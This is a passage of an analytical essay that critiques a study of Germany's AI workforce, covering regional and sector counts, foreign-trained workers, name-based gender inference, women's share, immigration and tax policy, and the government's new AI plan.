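SAP, Germany's largest software company, may be another reason for Baden-Württemberg's large AI workforce, which Interface attributes to the state's car and electronics manufacturers and its computing centres. Interface's city figures put about 11,500 AI workers in the Rhein-Neckar-Kreis, a district in the north of the state, which would be almost half of the state's total. SAP has its head office in this district. Interface mentions the university city of Heidelberg, which is not officially part of the district. Only 13 per cent of the state's AI workers, or about 3,200 people, are in the automotive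 sector, so a policy built around carmakers would miss most of the state's AI workforce.

### Where the foreign-trained workers are

Interface calls start-up economies Germany's "port of entry" for international AI talent and contrasts them with the industrial states. Its evidence is the share of AI workers with a foreign first degree, which is highest in Berlin. Multiplying each state's share by the size of its AI workforce gives a different result.

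| Place | AI workers (about) | Trained abroad | Number trained abroad (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin area | 17,500 | 38% | 6,700 |
| Munich area | 20,000 | 33% | 6,600 |
| Rhein-Neckar-Kreis | 11,500 | 31% | 3,600 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 20,000 | under 25% | under 5,000 |

Munich has about as many foreign-trained AI workers as Berlin, and Bavaria as a whole almost certainly has more. If only 21 per cent of AI workers in the rest of Bavaria were foreign-trained, as in Saxony-Anhalt, the state with the lowest share, Bavaria would have about 8,600. Many of them may work for start-ups, since Munich has plenty of those, but Interface doesn't give the foreign-trained share by type of employer.

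The data also don't justify the word "entry." They show where foreign-trained people worked in September 2025, and some of those people may have started elsewhere in Germany. Interface acknowledges that it cannot follow individuals between states or employers, though the job histories in the profiles might make that possible.

These regional shares don't fit the national figure either. Nationally, 49.8 per cent of Germany's AI workers took their first degree in Germany. No state has a foreign-trained share above 38 per cent, so the national foreign-trained share cannot be higher than that. Unless Interface calculated the two figures differently, at least 12 per cent of the workforce must have no identifiable country of training. If those records are missing, the recent rise in the German-trained share could partly reflect more complete education records in the profiles.

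### Which employers have AI workers

The table shows the sectors for which Interface gives a number in its text.

| Sector | AI workers (about) | Share of 117,000 |
|---|---|---|
| IT services | 27,000 | 23% |
| Education | 11,000 | 9% |
| Research institutes | 9,000 | 8% |
| Automotive | 6,500 | 6% |
| Industrial manufacturing | 5,800 | 5% |
| Electronics manufacturing | 5,100 | 4% |
| Healthcare | 3,500 | 3% |

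Interface writes that IT services, education and research together make up about a quarter of the talent pool, but they add up to 47,000 people, or 40 per cent. IT services alone make up close to a quarter, so the sentence may originally have described only that sector. Later in the paper, Interface attributes the figure of 27,000 to education and calls it the largest employer of AI talent.

The state figures show that the problem is more than an error in the text. In North Rhine-Westphalia, 20 per cent of AI workers are in IT services, the highest share of any state. The national share can't be higher than the highest state share, so IT services should have at most 23,400 AI workers nationwide. The national figure for education, by contrast, looks too low. Interface's shares for North Rhine-Westphalia, Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and Berlin imply about 13,000 AI workers at educational institutions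 in those four states, more than the 11,000 it reports for the whole country.

The figures for IT services and education are consistent when combined. The two sectors employ about a third of AI workers in North Rhine-Westphalia, Bavaria and Berlin, and their 38,000 AI workers nationwide are about a third of the German total. Interface has probably counted several thousand people in education under IT services.

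This affects one of its main recommendations, which is to help researchers and graduates move from universities into industry. Universities and research institutes have 20,000 AI workers in the published figures, but perhaps 26,000 if education's real share is about 15 per cent. If a tenth of them moved to the three industrial sectors, those sectors would have 11 to 15 per cent more AI workers. Germany's rank would not change, because the count includes these people wherever they work.

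There is good evidence that Germany needs such moves. EFI finds that the country is strong in research, average in patents and comparatively weak at developing innovative products. Germany produced nine notable AI models between 2023 and 2025, mostly at research institutions. France produced eleven, although Interface counts only about a quarter as many AI workers there as in Germany.

### Advice for industry and healthcare

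Interface wants the government to expand the industrial AI workforce, which has about 17,400 people in the automotive, industrial and electronics sectors. It sees this workforce as a good match with Germany's strengths. It recommends public training for small suppliers, since companies like Volkswagen can train their own staff.

The focus on small companies makes sense. In 2025, 57 per cent of German companies with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23 per cent of those with 10 to 49, according to the Eurostat figures in EFI's report. These surveys count a company that occasionally uses a chatbot the same as one that runs its production with AI, so the real difference may be larger.

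New jobs in industry are less likely. German industry lost 496,000 jobs, or 7.1 per cent, between the start of 2019 and the end of 2025, according to the ifo Institut's *Deutsche Industrie verlor seit 2019 fast eine halbe Million Arbeitsplätze* (2026). A shrinking carmaker can still hire machine learning engineers, but it has good reason to retrain existing staff instead. Services gained more than 2.2 million jobs over the same period, mainly in health, social work and public administration.

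Interface also advises companies to hold on to senior staff. In an unpublished analysis, it found that the number of AI workers at director level fell by about 6 per cent between 2024 and 2025. If this figure refers to Germany, which is unclear, it is another reason to doubt that the German AI workforce doubled over the same period.

Interface worries most about the shortage of AI workers in healthcare. Health is a priority in the national AI strategy, but the sector has only about 3,500 AI workers, which Interface calls a "binding constraint" on the sector's digital transformation. It proposes university places and doctoral funding for programmes that combine medicine with machine learning, training for clinicians who want to work with health data, and money for hospitals to hire specialists.

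The number probably leaves out some people who work on medical AI. Interface's start-up data includes 2,469 German AI companies, of which 211 focus on health, the second most common focus. Some staff at these 211 may appear under software. EFI reports that AI accounts for 25.7 per cent of Siemens Healthcare's international patent applications, far more than at most large German companies. The company's engineers could easily appear under manufacturing.

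Hospitals also buy most of their software. A hospital that uses AI to examine X-rays needs people who can choose the system, connect it to patient records and notice when it fails, but not people who can build it. Interface's proposal to retrain clinicians therefore seems more useful than a target for the number of AI workers in healthcare. To show that staff shortages are the main constraint, Interface would need evidence that hospitals have abandoned AI projects because they couldn't find people to run them.

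### How Revelio Labs infers who is a woman

Online profiles rarely state whether someone is a man or a woman, so Revelio Labs infers it from first names. It uses national census records to calculate how likely a person with a given name is to be a woman, and counts anyone above 50 per cent as a woman. Interface leaves out people without a prediction, about 2.1 per cent of the EU data. Interface acknowledges that the method is less reliable for rare or ambiguous names and has only two categories.

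Inferring gender from first names works well for names like Stefan and Julia but is less reliable for Andrea, which is usually a woman's name in Germany and a man's name in Italy. If Revelio Labs uses the name records of the country where someone works, it would count an Italian man called Andrea as a woman after he moved to Munich.

A less obvious error comes from the 50 per cent rule. Suppose that 60 per cent of people called Kim are women. Revelio Labs would count every Kim as a woman. But in a profession with four men for every woman, most Kims are men:

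women : men = 6 × 1 : 4 × 4 = 6 : 16

Only 27 per cent of the Kims in that profession would be women. The method therefore overstates the number of women in AI when an ambiguous name leans female and understates it when the name leans male.

Most German first names clearly indicate a person's sex, so the overall error in the measured share of women is probably small. The error matters more for changes over time. Many Chinese given names do not indicate sex when written in Latin letters, so the falling share of Chinese-trained workers could change the measured share of women even if the real share stays the same.

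### Did women lose ground in Germany?

Women's share of Germany's tier 2 fell from 21.4 to 19.3 per cent, but if the tier really grew by 65 per cent, the number of women in it still rose by about half:

1.65 × 19.3 / 21.4 = 1.49

The tier grew from about 2,200 women and 8,100 men to about 3,300 women and 13,700 men. Women made up about 16 per cent of the increase. Their share of the tier fell because the number of men grew faster, by 69 per cent. The tier's overall growth of 65 per cent is doubtful, so the increase of 1,100 women may be due more to revised data than to hiring.

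The fall in women's share of tier 2 could also be due to chance. If Interface classified 1,000 German profiles each time, as it did in its 2025 paper, about 180 were in tier 2 in the first snapshot and 145 in the second. The change in women's share would then have a margin of error of nearly 9 percentage points, more than four times the reported fall. With 10,000 profiles per snapshot, the margin would be just under 3 points. Even if Interface classified every German profile, the margin would be about 2 points, about the size of the reported fall, if the people with profiles are treated as a sample of all AI workers.

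The evidence is slightly more convincing because women's share fell in all three German tiers, though the fall in tier 1 was only 0.3 points. Interface describes such small changes as "early signals rather than definitive trends", but its summary is less cautious and presents the fall as part of a loss of competitiveness.

The widening of the workforce parity gap from 19.2 to 23.3 percentage points looks more alarming. The second figure is consistent with the rest of the study, in which women make up 23.3 per cent of Germany's AI workers with today's mix of tiers. Women are about 47 per cent of the whole workforce, so the gap is nearly 24 points.

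The first figure, a gap of 19.2 points, doesn't fit the shares by tier. It would mean that women held about 28 per cent of AI jobs in April 2024. Their share was 30.4 per cent in tier 0 and below 23 per cent in the other two tiers, so roughly two thirds of the workforce would have had to be in tier 0. Today about a fifth is. If the mix of tiers was similar in 2024, the gap was already about 23 points and has widened by less than one point.

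There is much stronger evidence that women's share of AI jobs in Germany is low than that it has fallen. By this count, women hold fewer than a quarter of those jobs, and their share is below the EU average in every tier.

| Women's share, September 2025 | Germany | EU average | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | 28.9% | 36.7% | −7.8 |
| Tier 1 | 22.4% | 24.9% | −2.5 |
| Tier 2 | 19.3% | 20.9% | −1.6 |

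Germany is furthest behind in tier 0, the non-technical group. Two government programmes that Interface mentions, the MINT Action Plan and Klischeefrei, encourage young people to study science and technology and to choose careers regardless of stereotypes. They could help in tiers 1 and 2, where a technical degree matters, but a shortage of women engineers can't explain why Germany has so few women among its AI product managers and marketing staff. German women may also be less likely than German men to list AI on their profiles, a difference that would require no new education policy.

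### France and the argument about competitiveness

In France, women's share of tier 2 rose from 23.8 to 24.6 per cent. Comparing this with Science Business's growth figures shows that we can infer little about the number of women from their share.

| Tier 2 | Change in women's share (points) | Change in all workers | Change in women | Change in men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −2.1 | +65% | +49% | +69% |
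| France | +0.8 | −45% | −43% | −46% |

If the figures are right, France improved its share while losing more than two fifths of its women specialists. That loss is as doubtful as Germany's growth, but the two countries still illustrate the problem.

Interface suggests that women's share in France may have risen because foreign workers, who are more often men, became less common. For example, if France had 700 domestic specialists, 26 per cent of them women, and 300 foreign ones, 18.7 per cent of them women, women would make up 23.8 per cent of the total. If 134 of the foreign specialists then left, 109 of them men, women's share would rise to 24.6 per cent, even though there would be 25 fewer women.

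This is possible, but Interface gives no figure for women's share among foreign-trained workers in France. The explanation also fails in Germany. The German-trained share rose there too, so women's share should have gone up if foreign-trained workers are more often men, but it went down.

Interface argues that the lack of women makes Europe less competitive. Its best argument is that Germany is short of specialists and keeps recruiting from the same limited group. If as many women as men worked in tier 2, Germany would have about 10,400 more deep-learning specialists, an increase of 61 per cent.

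That is an argument for having more women in AI, but it doesn't show that a falling share is harmful when the number of women is rising. If the total stayed at 17,000 specialists, a return to 21.4 per cent would mean about 360 more women and 360 fewer men. Mixed teams might do better work, but the study contains no data on how women's share affects products, research or company growth.

The cause also lies partly outside the labour market. In OECD countries, women receive 22 per cent of bachelor's degrees and 29 per cent of master's degrees in information and communication technology (ICT). Employers could raise women's share above 19.3 per cent by recruiting more of these graduates, but they can't reach parity until more women choose the subject. A girl who chooses computer science at 16 would typically reach tier 2 about eight years later.

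### Money and visas

Germany's High-Tech Agenda, launched in 2025, is meant to attract and keep skilled people in companies and universities. It includes about €1.5 billion for AI, according to EFI. That sum covers AI in general, not only recruitment.

Money has not been the main limit so far. The national AI strategy had a budget of around €5 billion for 2018 to 2025, but the government had used only €2.8 billion for specific projects by the end of 2024. The unused €2.2 billion was more than the High-Tech Agenda now provides. EFI also found no reliable evaluation of what the spending achieved, so nobody knows whether it brought more researchers to Germany.

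German immigration law is already fairly generous to AI workers. The EU Blue Card is a residence permit for non-EU citizens with a degree and a sufficiently well-paid job offer. Since 2023, Germany has also given it to more IT specialists who have work experience but no degree. Germany issued 72 per cent of all Blue Cards in the EU in 2024, according to Interface.

That share makes Germany look more attractive than it is. It leaves out the many skilled workers France and the Netherlands bring in through their own national permits, and it covers doctors and engineers as well as AI workers. BCG's data show fewer highly skilled people arriving in Germany in 2025 than the year before, although Interface concludes that "attraction is working".

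A 2024 law also lets foreigners become German citizens sooner. It cut the required residence from eight years to five, or three in special cases, but parliament abolished the three-year route in 2025. In Berlin, naturalisations rose from 9,041 in 2023 to 39,041 in 2025. Interface has no figure for how many of them work in AI. German citizenship makes it easier for engineers to stay, but it also lets them move freely to other EU cities such as Amsterdam or Dublin.

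Interface thinks Germany's weakness is keeping people, and proposes judging policy by how many immigrants are still in the country after five years. This is a much better measure than the number of visas. When arrivals are steady, the number of foreign workers in a country is roughly:

foreign workers = arrivals per year × average stay in years

If 2,000 AI workers arrive each year and stay for four years, Germany has 8,000 of them at any time. Persuading them to stay for six years would raise that to 12,000, and so would attracting 1,000 more people every year.

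Many foreigners do find Germany a difficult place to settle. It came 42nd of 46 countries in the 2025 Expat Insider survey by InterNations, a network for people living abroad, and last for housing, administration, digital services and language. The survey isn't specific to AI workers. Interface recommends English-speaking public offices in AI centres, language courses that the state and employers fund jointly, and more housing. The first two are cheap compared with the €1.5 billion for AI. Housing is expensive and slow to build, but without more of it, attracting workers to Munich or Berlin will also raise rents there.

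Taxes on company shares are another obstacle. Start-ups often can't match the salaries of large companies, so they offer employees a stake in the business. In Germany, employees can owe tax on this benefit when they change jobs, or after 15 years at the latest, even if they haven't been able to sell their shares. An engineer who leaves with shares worth €50,000 could owe €21,000 in tax at a rate of 42 per cent, without having received any cash. EFI says this makes it harder for start-ups to hire highly qualified people. Changing the tax rules would not require a new programme, unlike most measures to attract talent.

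### Are there enough jobs for more AI workers?

German companies have about 109,000 unfilled IT jobs, according to Interface, and more than 85 per cent of companies report a shortage of specialists. The 109,000 vacancies include jobs for network administrators and support staff, so they don't measure the shortage of AI workers, although the number happens to be close to the size of the AI talent pool.

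The shortage may also be mainly of experienced people. In the United States, employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since 2024, while employment among older developers has grown. Interface fears that the same could happen in Germany. If it does, more graduates will not fill the vacancies, and companies that stop hiring beginners will have fewer experienced developers later.

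Oliver Falck, who heads the ifo Institute's research on innovation and digital change, has a broader objection. In *Deutschland schlecht auf KI-Boom vorbereitet* (ifo Institut, 2026), he says Germany can't make full use of AI because its high-tech sector is too small, its public administration is not digital enough, and its education system is adapting too slowly.

The ICT sector produces only 4.6 per cent of Germany's economic output, which puts the country in the lower middle of the EU. In 2025, Germany imported $11 billion more in ICT services than it exported. The number of AI companies supports Falck's first point. According to EFI, Germany has 1,980, or 24 per million inhabitants, and Canada has 2,318, or 56 per million.

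If this is right, training more AI workers will not be enough. Suppose German universities produced 5,000 more specialists a year but companies created only 2,000 more suitable jobs. The other 3,000, trained at taxpayers' expense, would have to take different work or join the AI workers who already leave for Switzerland, Britain and the United States.

However, the number of jobs is not fixed. Some of those graduates would start companies, and a good supply of specialists can persuade foreign companies to open offices. Germany and Canada both have about 60 AI workers for every AI company, which suggests that the workforce and the number of companies grow together but doesn't show which grows first. Germany has more trouble growing AI companies than founding them. Start-ups make up 31 per cent of its AI companies, nearly the same share as in the United States, but growth is harder partly because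 there is less money. Investors from the whole EU put $13.1 billion of venture capital into AI in 2025, while American investors put in $119.8 billion.

One of ifo's own findings also supports training. A lack of expertise is the most common reason why companies abandon planned AI projects, according to trend.at's *Ifo* (2026), a news agency report on the analysis. Most of these companies probably need developers who can connect an existing model to their data, and managers who can tell whether it is worth the cost, rather than someone who can design a neural network. Tier 1 and general AI knowledge matter more for this than tier 2, where Germany already ranks fourth.

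The problem starts at school, where about 40 per cent of German pupils in year eight do not reach the second level of computer and information skills in the test that ifo cites. Immigration policy cannot make up for that, because most future employees of German companies are already in German schools.

Public administration is slow as well. Authorities in the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Austria widely offer forms pre-filled with data they already hold, while Germany is still experimenting with them. Better digital services would help citizens and companies and ease some of the problems foreign workers complain about. To provide these services, the administration would need its own AI and software specialists and would have to compete with private employers to hire them.

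Ifo carried out the analysis for the Chamber of Industry and Commerce for Munich and Upper Bavaria, which represents companies with an interest in a stronger technology sector and simpler administration. That interest may have influenced which problems the analysis covers, but the figures on schools and trade don't depend on it. EFI's report gives a somewhat better picture of German companies. The share using AI rose from 11.6 per cent in 2023 to 26 per cent in 2025. That was the eighth-highest share in the EU, far behind Denmark's 42 per cent.

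The government presented its own plan at its digital summit on 2 November 2026, the same day as ifo's criticism. The plan has 18 key measures and measurable goals for companies, public authorities and German technology, according to mobiFlip's *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* (2026). The government wants Germany to be a "sovereign AI nation" and closer to the United States and China by 2030, according to *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026).

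Menhard (2026) reports in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* that digital minister Karsten Wildberger wants to invest above all in AI for the public sector. This would address one of ifo's three concerns. Menhard criticises the summit for leaving out social questions, such as whether people can reach authorities online and whether those authorities protect their privacy.

The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights group, considers the plan more of a report than a strategy (*Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie*, 2026). It also notes that the target year is one year after the current parliamentary term ends, so a different government may have to answer for the results. The plan's measurable goals are still an improvement on the earlier AI strategy, which spent €2.8 billion without a reliable evaluation.
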